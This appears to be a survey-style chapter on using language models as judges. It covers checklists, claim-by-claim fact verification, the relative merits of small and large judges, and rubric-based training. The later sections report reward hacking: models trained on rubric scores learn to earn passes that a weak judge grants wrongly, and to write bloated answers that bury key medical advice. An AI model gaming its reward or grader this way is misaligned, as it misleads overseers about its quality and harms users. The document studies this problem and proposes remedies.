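Agreement between judges can rise a lot without any gain in accuracy. Suppose two judges each get 80% of yes/no items right. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of the items, because both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. If they make the same errors, they agree on every item but are still right on only 80%. A checklist that leads judges to read a question in the same way can raise agreement partly by making them share errors. The correlation with human judgements in *CheckEval* is therefore better evidence that scores are correct than agreement between judges is.

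The same distinction applies to *Prosa*, the Brazilian Portuguese benchmark on which three judges ranked 16 models identically. Malaquias Junior and colleagues conclude that splitting the judgement matters more than the choice of judge, and that weaker, cheaper judges are therefore good enough. Their cheapest judge, Gemini 3 Flash, costs about $2.10 per model graded, compared with about $7 for GPT-4.1.

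But Gemini 3 Flash isn't a weak model. When tested on *Prosa* itself, it scored 78.8, ahead of the other two judges, GPT-4.1 (74.8) and Sabiá-4 (70.2). And GPT-5.2 wrote the items after reading responses from three strong models. The experiment shows that a cheap judge can reproduce an expensive judge's ranking, but it includes no small judge and no comparison with people.

Two other papers from 2025 report more favourable results for small or open judges. *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* introduces CE-Judge, a multilingual method that uses checklists with an open model and needs no extra training. Across three benchmarks, it generally did better than the baselines and about as well as GPT-4o. However, GPT-4o is no longer a very strong judge to compare against, since it did little better than guessing on the hard items in RubricEval. *Rubrics as Rewards*, which uses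 rubric scores to train models, reports that rubrics help smaller judges match human preferences more closely.

### Longer instructions don't replace short questions

An evaluator could also try to help a small judge by putting more guidance into one prompt. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested 37 models from 2024 and early 2025 with five kinds of prompt. The models had to detect harmful content, leaked personal information, false statements and similar problems in 534 examples, which one person had labelled.

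Among the 12 models that passed the early rounds, those with at least 32B parameters did best with the more elaborate prompts, especially one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The smaller open models did better with simpler instructions, except Qwen2.5 14B, which also did best with step-by-step reasoning. Biskupski and Kleber conclude that most small models can't use additional guidance.

These prompts weren't checklists, so the result doesn't contradict RocketEval. It may help explain why the small judges in the previous studies gained so little from a list they had to apply by themselves. A judge given a long list of criteria in one prompt still has to decide which criterion applies, check it and weigh the results, whereas RocketEval's judges only had to answer one short question at a time.

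An extra call to the judge model doesn't help by itself either. Biskupski and Kleber had six models review and correct their own verdicts, and nearly all the results got worse. The two smallest models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, had the largest drops.

The two studies seem to disagree about how consistent small judges are. RocketEval's small judges often changed their answers, whereas all 12 judges in the 2026 study agreed with themselves at least 95.5% of the time over five runs. Gemma 2 9B was more consistent than GPT-4o. The difference probably comes from both the models and the temperature, which controls randomness. At temperature 0, a judge that gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 will nearly always answer yes, so its uncertainty doesn't show in repeated runs.

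### A 4B judge in 2026

Small models have improved a lot since RocketEval's experiments, and on RuVerBench's research reports Qwen3.5 9B came fairly close to the best judges.

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, report an even smaller gap on a simpler task. Their benchmark has 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of facts, such as the songs by Bruno Mars that received a certain award nomination. Grading works in four steps:

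1. A program splits the model's answer and the reference answer into separate entries.
2. It pairs the entries by the words they share, choosing the set of pairs with the greatest total overlap.
3. A judge marks each pair as correct or incorrect. Any entry in the model's answer that has no partner automatically counts as incorrect.
4. The program calculates an F1 score from the results.

The standard judge is GPT-OSS-120B. To test whether a smaller model could replace it, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran had three other models grade the same 9,045 answers from Claude Opus 4.6. The last two columns compare each model's scores with the 120B judge's, answer by answer.

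| Judge | Average score | Average difference | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.346 | – | – |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.362 | 0.022 | 0.973 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.345 | 0.024 | 0.966 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.354 | 0.022 | 0.972 |

The 4B and 27B judges were equally close to the 120B judge. When Qwen 3.5 4B answered the questions itself, without extended reasoning, it scored only 5.1 out of 100. It knew hardly any of the facts it was grading, but it didn't need to because each grading call included the correct entry.

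The judge's task is so limited that a simple rule can do it fairly well without a language model. People marked 3,313 entries from three models' answers, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed with them on 92.8%. A program agreed with them on 89.3% by accepting any entry whose word overlap with the reference was at least 0.5. The three smaller judges were not checked against human labels, so their results show only that they grade like the 120B model.

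Easy cases also raise the correlations. Each judge gave 37.8% to 39.7% of the answers a score of zero, and many of those answers were probably wrong in obvious ways. A comparison limited to disputed entries would be a harder test for the small judges.

Small differences between judges can matter on a leaderboard. With the 120B judge, Claude Opus 4.7 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.4 points out of 100. Switching to the 27B judge raises Opus 4.6's score by about 1.5 points. An evaluator using a smaller judge should therefore grade every system with that same judge and shouldn't compare the results with scores from another.

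## Weak and strong verifiers checking claim by claim

A checklist starts from what the evaluator wants to see in a response, whereas fact-checkers often split the response into claims and check each one against evidence. Researchers can give the same claims to a weak model and a strong one, so they can test directly whether splitting helps weak judges more than strong ones.

### From a text to a verdict

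The model that checks the claims is the verifier. It can be an LLM judge, or a smaller model trained only to decide whether one text supports another. The usual pipeline has four steps:

1. A language model splits the text into claims.
2. A search program looks for evidence on each claim, for example on Wikipedia or through Google.
3. The verifier compares each claim with its evidence and returns a score from 0 to 1.
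4. A formula combines the scores, and the text counts as supported if the result is high enough.

For the kettle reply, the first step might produce "The customer will get a full refund" and "The refund will take three working days". The evidence is the shop's policy, which supports the first claim and contradicts the second. No claim covers what to do with the broken kettle, because the reply leaves that out. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) tests a remedy for such omissions, splitting a reference answer instead of the response.

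FActScore, the early method for checking biographies, reports the share of supported claims. Most of the studies below need a yes or no for the whole text, so they use stricter rules. Either every claim must pass, or the harmonic mean of the scores must be above 0.5.

### The same claims, three verifiers

*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) investigated why earlier studies disagreed about whether splitting helps. It compared AlignScore (an older model with 355 million parameters) with MiniCheck (a 7B model trained for fact-checking) and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini also did the splitting, using instructions from three published methods. FActScore's instructions are to extract the smallest possible facts, while VeriScore's are to extract only verifiable claims.

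The first table shows balanced accuracy on WICE, a set of single statements from Wikipedia. Hu and colleagues left GPT-4o-mini out of this test because its prompt was written for Google results.

| Splitting method | Claims per text | AlignScore | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 54.8 | 80.0 |
| VeriScore | 2.6 | 52.2 | 74.7 |
| Wice | 3.1 | 56.3 | 76.8 |
| FActScore | 3.9 | 56.9 | 71.1 |

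Splitting texts into claims with FActScore's instructions raised the score of AlignScore, the weak verifier, by two points and lowered that of MiniCheck, the strong one, by nine. AlignScore was still close to the 50% that guessing gives. Its gain amounts to about nine more correct verdicts on more than 350 texts, and it disappeared when Llama 3.1 8B did the splitting. MiniCheck's published rates imply that, after splitting, it rejected 22 more supported texts and only five more unsupported ones. It was still 14 points ahead of AlignScore.

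FELM contains 184 longer texts, all ChatGPT answers to general-knowledge questions. FActScore's instructions split each into an average of 8.7 claims. The acceptance rates for unsupported answers in the next table are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Verifier and input | Supported answers accepted | Unsupported answers accepted | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
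| AlignScore, whole answer | 39% | 38% | 45.9 | 50.9 |
| AlignScore, split | 74% | 65% | 64.3 | 54.5 |
| MiniCheck, whole answer | 38% | 25% | 48.1 | 56.8 |
| MiniCheck, split | 81% | 68% | 67.5 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole answer | 79% | 48% | 71.6 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, split | 47% | 32% | 54.3 | 57.9 |

MiniCheck's 19-point rise in F1 after splitting does not seem to be a real improvement, though Hu and colleagues count it as one. MiniCheck accepted far more of both the supported and the unsupported answers, and its balanced accuracy fell slightly. Since 99 of the 184 answers are supported, a verifier that accepted everything would get an F1 of 70, which is higher than MiniCheck's score after splitting.

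GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, accepted fewer answers after splitting. How the verifiers use evidence may explain the difference. AlignScore and MiniCheck compare a text with each search result separately and keep the highest score. A single result rarely supports a whole answer, but one of ten results may well seem to support a short claim. GPT-4o-mini checks a text against all the results together, so it has less trouble with whole answers. Once an answer is split, one confidently rejected claim is enough to get the whole answer rejected, because nine scores of 0.99 and one of 0.01 have a harmonic mean of only 0.09.

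The effect was very large for Bing Chat's responses, which FActScore's instructions split into an average of 58 claims each. GPT-4o-mini accepted 84% of the supported responses when it read them whole and 17% after they were split.

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting generally helps weak verifiers and harms strong ones. They tested only three verifiers, which is limited evidence for a general rule, and the effect also depends on how the answer is split. Splitting with VeriScore's instructions produced about five claims per FELM answer and raised GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy from 65.3 to 67.3.

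### Easier claims, more noise

Hu and colleagues explain their results as a trade-off. A short claim is easier to check than a long text, but each extra claim needs its own search, and the splitting can introduce mistakes. They write the change in accuracy as

A(small) · (1 − E) − A(whole) · (1 − e).

Here A is the verifier's accuracy on texts of a given complexity, e is the chance that a bad search spoils the check of the whole text, and E is the chance that bad splitting or bad searches spoil the check of the claims.

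Suppose e is 5% and E is 15%. If a weak verifier is right on 60% of whole texts and 75% of small claims, checking claim by claim raises its overall accuracy from 57% to 64%. For a strong verifier that is right on 85% of whole texts and 90% of small claims, overall accuracy falls from 81% to 77%. With this much noise, a verifier that is right on 90% of whole texts would lose accuracy even if it judged every small claim correctly.

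The formula is only an illustration, because Hu and colleagues didn't measure E or e. It also leaves out the combining step. If every claim must pass, A(small) has to be the accuracy of the combined result, which can be much lower than the accuracy on one claim.

Their best evidence for the trade-off comes from 3,000 texts they built by joining one to nine statements from Bing Chat responses. GPT-4o then split each text into a fixed number of claims. For single statements, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For texts with five statements, F1 rose from 0.75 without splitting to 0.86 with three or four claims, then fell to 0.79 with nine. The best number of claims was never higher than the number of statements.

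Another test is less convincing because some of its labels are probably wrong. Hu and colleagues added the preceding sentences to each WICE statement and kept the original label, but the added sentences may contain unsupported statements of their own. MiniCheck's balanced accuracy on the unsplit texts dropped from 80.0 to 55.5, and splitting raised it by one point at most.

### How splitting damages a claim

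Hu and colleagues also read cases where a verifier judged the whole text correctly but went wrong when the text was split into claims, and they found four kinds of error.

| Error | Original text | After splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Lost context | France cancelled 183 Pakistanis' visas because Imran Khan had criticised President Macron | "French authorities cancelled the visas of 183 Pakistani citizens" |
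| Ambiguity | Robert Koch discovered the tuberculosis bacterium in 1882 | "The bacterium was discovered in 1882" |
| Over-splitting | A chatbot's answer about the Su-57 fighter aircraft | Separate claims about delays and budget limits, plus "I am an AI language model" |
| Changed meaning | Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank | Claims that Marcos and Rizal did not found it |

Lost context can let a false text pass, because the verifier no longer checks why the visas were cancelled. Changed meaning is worse, because the false statement about the World Bank has become two true ones. An ambiguous claim may bring up evidence about a different bacterium. Splitting a text into too many claims mainly hurts supported texts, because each extra claim is one more that the verifier could wrongly reject.

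FActScore's instructions led to more over-splitting, while VeriScore's more often led to lost context. GPT-4o counted these errors, and its judgements matched people's on 83% of a sample of 100 splits.

When a model reviewed the claims for these errors and rewrote them, GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy on FELM with FActScore's instructions rose from 57.9 to 67.0. That is less than two points above its score on whole answers, so the review mostly recovered accuracy that splitting had lost. Some of the gain may also come from splitting less, because the reviewing model could leave a text whole.

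### Tests without a search

If the evaluator supplies the evidence, bad searches can't explain a loss. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024), which introduced the verifier of that name, ran this test on data sets with about 13,000 claims. Most claims contained two to four facts, and a claim passed only if every fact in it did. The table gives balanced accuracy for seven of the eight verifiers, from weakest to strongest.

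| Verifier | Whole claim | Change after splitting |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC-CV | 62.1 | −3.3 |
| QAFactEval | 66.5 | −1.9 |
| SummaC-ZS | 67.9 | +1.2 |
| AlignScore | 70.4 | +1.1 |
| MiniCheck-RBTA | 72.7 | +0.5 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 74.7 | −1.4 |
| GPT-4 | 75.3 | +0.3 |

Splitting hurt the two weakest verifiers most, which seems to contradict a general rule that weak verifiers benefit from it. It also doubled the cost of using GPT-4, from $107 to $212. Tang and colleagues advise against splitting unless it clearly improves accuracy, though they note it may still help a search program find evidence. *DecMetrics* (2025) also found a slight loss and attributes it to the rule that every claim must pass, under which a text can fail because of one unimportant claim that is hard to verify.

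*AtomCite* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with much stronger models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether a cited page in a scanned document supports a claim. Their accuracy was about 93% when they checked each claim whole. Splitting the claims into smaller facts lowered it by 1.2 to 1.8 points, although GPT's drop could be due to chance.

Qian and colleagues also tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on five other benchmarks. Checking a response claim by claim beat judging it in a single call in all ten comparisons. On RAGTruth, for example, Qwen's F1 rose from 49.5 to 71.2. On FaithBench, however, the models' balanced accuracy rose only from 51% and 53% to 57%.

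The two groups took different tests, so the results don't prove that splitting helps weak models and harms strong ones. The small models went from judging a whole response in one call to checking its claims separately. The large models already checked claims separately and went on to check smaller facts. The results are consistent with splitting helping up to a point and then hurting, whatever the strength of the verifier.

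### Fitting the claims to the verifier

The best size for a claim, if there is one, may differ between verifiers. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) measured several verifiers' confidence, defined as the gap between the probabilities of "true" and "false", on texts with one to 16 facts. With retrieved evidence, Llama 3 8B was most confident on single facts, an older Llama 7B on two facts and T5 3B on four.

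Lu and colleagues then trained a small network to decide repeatedly whether to split a claim in two or stop. They rewarded the network when the verifier became more confident. This worked for texts from the search service Perplexity. On those with four facts, with Llama 3 8B as the verifier, accuracy was 66%, compared with 48% for FActScore's instructions. On ChatGPT's four-fact texts, confidence also rose, but accuracy was 65%, compared with 84% for FActScore's instructions. Lu and colleagues describe the accuracy gains on ChatGPT's texts as negligible, but here accuracy was 19 points lower.

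Accuracy is a poor measure on these texts. Several of the compared methods scored exactly 83.5%, probably because the verifier rejected every text. An evaluator who uses this method still needs some labelled texts to check whether higher confidence comes with better verdicts.

In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B as the splitter. They first trained it to imitate claims written by the 405B version. They then rewarded it for using the right format, leading the verifier to the right verdict, and writing claims that passed a quality checklist applied by a 70B judge. The table gives the average balanced accuracy over six test settings, with MiniCheck as the verifier.

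| Splitter | Claims per text | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, FActScore's instructions | 22.9 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, VeriScore's instructions | 8.3 | 69.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, new instructions | 7.8 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, new instructions | 8.7 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 8.1 | 71.4 |

Using a splitter fifty times as large added only two points, while replacing FActScore's instructions with VeriScore's added five, so splitting probably doesn't require an expensive model. Training the splitter with a reward based only on the verifier's success led it to write fewer, broader claims and do worse on FELM than before training.

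The comparison doesn't include unsplit texts, so it can't show whether splitting was worthwhile. On FELM, MiniCheck reached a balanced accuracy of 56.4 with the trained splitter. In the similar test by Hu and colleagues, it reached 56.8 when it read the answers whole.

### Evidence for each claim

A claim may also be easy to check only if the verifier gets the right evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 claims. People labelled each claim and marked the sentences in news articles that justified the label. Qwen3-14B then judged whether the rumours were true. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for true and false rumours.

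| What the verifier received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole rumour with all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Claims, each with all the evidence | 0.581 |
| Claims, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| Claims with all the evidence and correct labels | 0.587 |
| Claims with their own evidence and correct labels | 0.627 |

Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting helps only when each claim comes with its own evidence and a reliable label. The second condition is demanding, because the labels in the last row came from people who had already done the verifier's job on every claim. Even with those labels, the gain was only six points. Without them, splitting the rumour into claims with their own evidence did slightly worse than leaving it whole.

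Matching evidence to each claim seemed to limit the damage from wrong verdicts. On a smaller test set, with Qwen's own verdicts in place of the correct labels, the score was 0.596 with matched evidence and 0.434 with all the evidence repeated for each claim. On MMM-Fact, a larger collection without matched evidence or claim labels, splitting lowered the score by 6.7 points.

Akhter and colleagues also suggest that an unsure verifier should abstain instead of guessing, but their evidence is thin. A second model answered "unverified" on 35% of the claims, compared with 16% for Qwen, yet its verdicts led to about the same final scores.

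*Verification Without Sufficiency* (Kumar, 2026) shows how much a very small verifier can gain from being given the right question. One test question asks which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. One paragraph names the actress, Shirley Temple, and another gives her position. The second doesn't mention the film, so a verifier that sees only that paragraph and the full question can't tell that the paragraph is relevant.

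Kumar tested a verifier with 184 million parameters on questions of this kind, measuring how often it scored a relevant later paragraph above an irrelevant one. The verifier succeeded 55% of the time with the full question, hardly better than chance, and 84% of the time with a sub-question from the data set's own correct breakdown. It succeeded 64% of the time when Qwen2.5-7B wrote the sub-question after reading the top search result. When Qwen wrote it from the question alone, the verifier succeeded 53% of the time, no better than with the full question.

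## What a list of small questions misses

Claim-by-claim checking can't detect what a response leaves out. If the shop corrected the refund time in the kettle reply, both claims would match the policy and the reply would get full marks, although the customer still wouldn't know what to do with the broken kettle.

A checklist catches this omission only if someone wrote an item about the kettle. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) notes that an evaluator can't apply a criterion missing from its rubric. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in grading software changes. A change can violate a requirement that no item mentions and lose no points, even if the judge answers every item correctly.

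A checklist can also miss faults in how the parts of a response fit together. The reply could tell the customer to throw the kettle away and then say that the refund will start once the shop has received the kettle. It would still pass the items on the refund amount, the refund time and the kettle, because each item covers a single statement and none covers whether the statements are consistent.

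Longer lists help, but the survey of rubrics by Chen and colleagues cites a proof that for any fixed, finite list of criteria, some standard of quality has no correlation with the list's scores. The proof doesn't show that anyone holds such a standard, so what lists miss on real tasks matters more than this theoretical limit.

### Splitting the answer or splitting the reference

An evaluator who has a reference answer can split either the reference or the candidate answer. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, by Xinran Zhang, compares the two. The judge receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labels the candidate supported, partially supported or unsupported. A correct answer that leaves out part of the reference counts as partially supported. Zhang tested four prompts, each designed for a single call to the judge.

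| Design | What the judge does |
|---|---|
| Candidate split | Lists the claims in the candidate and checks each against the reference |
| Holistic | Considers correctness, completeness and unsupported detail without listing claims |
| Reference split | Lists the claims in the reference and checks whether the candidate covers each |
| Both | Makes both lists |

The test used 200 questions from each of three benchmarks, with two candidate answers per question. One candidate was an exact copy of the reference. In ASQA, whose questions have several valid readings, the other candidate covered only the first half of the readings. In QAMPARI, whose answers are lists, it gave the first half of the list. In TruthfulQA, it was usually a common misconception. The next table shows the percentage of correct labels on the 400 ASQA candidates.

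| Judge | Candidate split | Holistic | Reference split | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0 | 69.8 | 86.8 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 80.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 90.0 |

Splitting the candidate was 7 to 16 points less accurate than the holistic instructions, while splitting the reference was 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate.

One question is about when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. The reference answer gives 28 July 1923 and adds that work on the arch began on 26 October 1928, while the candidate answer gives only the 1923 date. When Opus split the candidate answer, it had only that correct date to check, and it marked the answer as supported. It identified the omission under the other two designs recorded for this question, which were judging the answer as a whole and splitting the reference.

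Gemini Flash Lite scored close to 50% on ASQA when it split the candidate, about what a judge would score by calling every candidate supported. It recognised only 12.5% of the incomplete answers this way, compared with 45.5% under the holistic instructions and 74.5% when it split the reference. With the reference split, it scored slightly higher than Opus did with the holistic instructions. It trailed Opus by 23 points when both split the candidate, 15 when both used the holistic instructions, and 11 when both split the reference.

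Splitting the reference used 28% to 29% more tokens than the holistic design. Making both lists used over 70% more and was less accurate than splitting the reference alone.

The wording of the instructions could explain part of the gap, since the holistic version mentions completeness and the main candidate-split version doesn't. But when Zhang tested a candidate split that asks for completeness on 50 candidates, Opus stayed at 78%, compared with 88% to 94% for three holistic versions. The answer form may matter more. Opus scored 80% when it got the holistic instructions but had to fill in the candidate split's lists of claims. A judge may be less likely to look for missing content when the form has no space for it, although a difference of two points on 50 candidates is only one case.

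The best design also depends on the type of fault. On QAMPARI, the holistic design already scored above 99%, so the reference split added cost but barely improved accuracy. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers contradict the reference, the candidate split beat the holistic design by 0.5 to 3.3 points. For example, one candidate answer was that you have to drive on the right, but according to the reference, it depends on the country. Opus judged this answer partially supported under the holistic instructions, but correctly judged it unsupported when it split the candidate.

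The constructed labels favour the reference split. An ASQA answer is labelled partially supported because it omits half of the reference's answers, and splitting the reference checks for almost exactly that. Readers may be less strict. Zhang labelled 60 candidates by hand and disagreed with the constructed labels on nine, all incomplete ASQA answers that seemed good enough. One gives the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution but not the date of its passage.

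The order of the designs reversed under the hand labels. Opus was right on 54 of the 60 with the candidate split, 52 with the holistic design and 50 with the reference split, compared with 53, 55 and 59 under the constructed labels. These differences are small, and the hand labels come from one person who may have seen the judges' verdicts. But the reversal shows that an evaluator has to decide whether an omission matters before choosing what to split.

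In the kettle example, the policy is the reference. Splitting it produces an item about throwing the kettle away, but perhaps also one about return postage for unwanted goods, which this customer doesn't need. The manager's original checklist is roughly a reference split without the irrelevant parts. It misses the opposite kind of error from claim checking. If the reply also falsely promised a free toaster, no item would catch that.

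### One passage or the whole text

An evaluator can also grade a long response piece by piece. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tests this on deep research agents, AI systems that search for information in many steps and then write a report. The researchers had a language model insert one fault into a single step or passage of each existing run. Two people checked that the altered version contained the fault and the original didn't. The benchmark has 140 faults in reasoning, 132 in tool use and 200 in reports.

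The judge scores the original and the altered version separately, and succeeds only if the original gets the higher score. A tie counts as a failure, so a judge that gives most texts the same score can end up near 0%. The table shows the percentage of faults that each of four judges detected, using either one overall score or a rubric of several dimensions.

| Judge and material | Whole | Whole, rubric | Piece | Piece, rubric |
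|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 3.6 | 0.7 | 25.7 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.3 | 21.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 25.0 | 24.1 | 55.7 | 55.4 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 22.9 | 37.1 | 56.4 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, report | 10.5 | 14.5 | 25.4 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, report | 14.5 | 39.5 | 37.6 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, report | 12.5 | 32.5 | 23.2 | 56.9 |
| GPT-5.4, report | 32.0 | 38.0 | 34.8 | 55.3 |

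In all 16 comparisons, judges found more faults when they judged single pieces. The test probably overstates this method's advantage, because it gives the judge the altered piece. In practice, nobody knows where the fault is, so the judge has to score every piece, and chance differences in the other scores can hide the fault.

The rubric helped every judge evaluate reports. On single reasoning steps, it lowered the scores of the two Qwen models by 6 and 13 points and made almost no difference to the stronger judges. Scoring several dimensions seems to make judging harder for a model that already has trouble following the material.

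In a breakdown for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the models missed different faults depending on whether they judged the whole or its pieces. When they judged the whole, they were worse at detecting local problems, such as an agent that stops making progress, missing evidence, incomplete coverage or poor wording. They were worse at detecting problems that depend on context when they judged pieces. For example, they were more likely to miss an agent that reflects only superficially on its work or a text that drifts away from the user's question. An evaluator can run both methods, but even in the best result in the table, over 40% of the faults went undetected.

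### Qualities that no item names

Some qualities belong to a text as a whole, such as how deep an analysis goes or how well it handles competing interpretations. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rubrics capture these qualities in legal work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, following instructions on depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgement and nuance. Fifty-one lawyers judged the answers. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with a rubric written by legal experts or compared the answers in pairs.

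Rankings from pairwise comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for rankings from rubric scores. The gap is much smaller for single judgements. The lawyers preferred the better answer in 66.9% of comparisons, while it got the higher rubric score 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 for a rubric score.

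The items often failed to separate answers of different quality. When Yang and colleagues compared these answers item by item, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Most items presumably asked for things that all three versions either contained or lacked. *OPD Before RL* (2026), which trains models on rubric scores, reports an extreme case. Late in one training run, all eight answers got full marks for 41.2% of the questions, so the rubric could no longer rank them.

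Length may explain part of the lawyers' result, because the better answers were usually longer. In 300 further comparisons, the researchers rewrote the weaker answer to reverse which answer was longer. They estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance. Without that part, the comparisons would be right about 56% of the time, hardly better than the rubric scores. A longer legal analysis may really be better, though, and rubric scores may also depend on length.

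The experiment also changes two things at once, because a rubric splits the judgement and scores each answer alone, while a comparison does neither. No lawyer gave a single answer an overall score, which would have helped separate the two effects. All eight language models tested as judges also did better with comparisons. GPT-5.4 did worse with the rubric partly because the penalties cancelled out the extra points that better answers earned.

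### Training a model to pass the checklist

Developers also use checklist scores to train models. The model writes several answers to each request, a judge marks the checklist for each answer, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. After many rounds, the model has learned to produce whatever earns a "yes", including answers that exploit the judge's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking.

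In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). On the model's answers before this training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical items and 76% of science items, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both subjects.

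Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted how many of the model's newly passed items the whole panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, these false gains rose from 39% to 65% of newly passed items in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, they stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

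GPT-4o-mini's mistakes were much less common before training, when about 10% of its verdicts on medical items were wrong passes. A weak judge that is good enough for comparing finished chatbots may therefore be a poor choice for training one, because training pushes the chatbot towards answers the judge wrongly passes.

The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. The most common, at 33%, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part item. Others included crediting something the answer only implied and accepting an answer on the right topic that didn't make the required point.

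In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested how little content a judge may need to pass an item. They took 1,000 answers from training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied a particular item. GPT-4o-mini still passed 82.0% of the items it had passed before, and GPT-5.4-mini still passed 69.8%. In one case, the item required the answer to ask where the patient lived, and the judge passed an answer that only mentioned that medical guidelines differ between regions.

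### Correct verdicts and worse answers

A better judge doesn't make up for an incomplete checklist. The panel of three models compared answers from a model before and after it was trained on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of requests, but without it, the panel preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

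Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in what the items cover. About 90% of the rubric weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to correctness or things to avoid. It is much easier to list the facts that belong in an answer than every way the answer could mislead or ramble. The evidence is a correlation, and all the quality ratings come from language models.

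*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also blames the formula. After Qwen3-4B was trained on a weighted sum of medical items, its score on HealthBench's checklists rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on separate criteria written by doctors, which measure whether the response makes the right decision for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case, including one that the advice to see a doctor shouldn't be buried in the text.

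The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to see how the reward changed. Naming a relevant medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. They then trained the model with the same items combined in other ways.

| Training reward | Checklist score | Doctors' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
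| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Groups of items that must all pass | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with conditions for failure | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| One overall score based on the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Grouping the items recovered about a third of the loss, while shorter answers recovered almost none. More surprisingly, the last row shows that a judge that read the whole checklist and gave one score worked as well as the best grouping. In RocketEval, by contrast, a very small judge ranked chatbots much better when a program calculated the score. The results probably differ because the scores served different purposes. A model in training can make up for a missed decision by collecting easy points, and when the score is a fixed sum, it can learn exactly what each point is worth.

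None of the rewards brought the model's score on the doctors' criteria back to 54.1. The damage also varies by subject. When two judges compared creative and other writing without a rubric, they almost always preferred the model trained on the weighted sum.

### Making the score harder to exploit

Several remedies make the judge look for evidence. Fan and Yoon have it give each item three scores and use the lowest: whether the answer meets the requirement, whether it contains the required content, and whether evidence supports it. Their full method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a medical question-answering test, by 6 to 20 points over ordinary checklist training. It also changes the training questions, the weights and the wording of the items, so the gain can't be credited to the three scores alone. *OPD Before RL* found answers that earned credit by claiming to be correct, and their scores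 fell when they were regraded by a judge that had to quote supporting text. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses code where possible and shows the judge only the material needed for each item.

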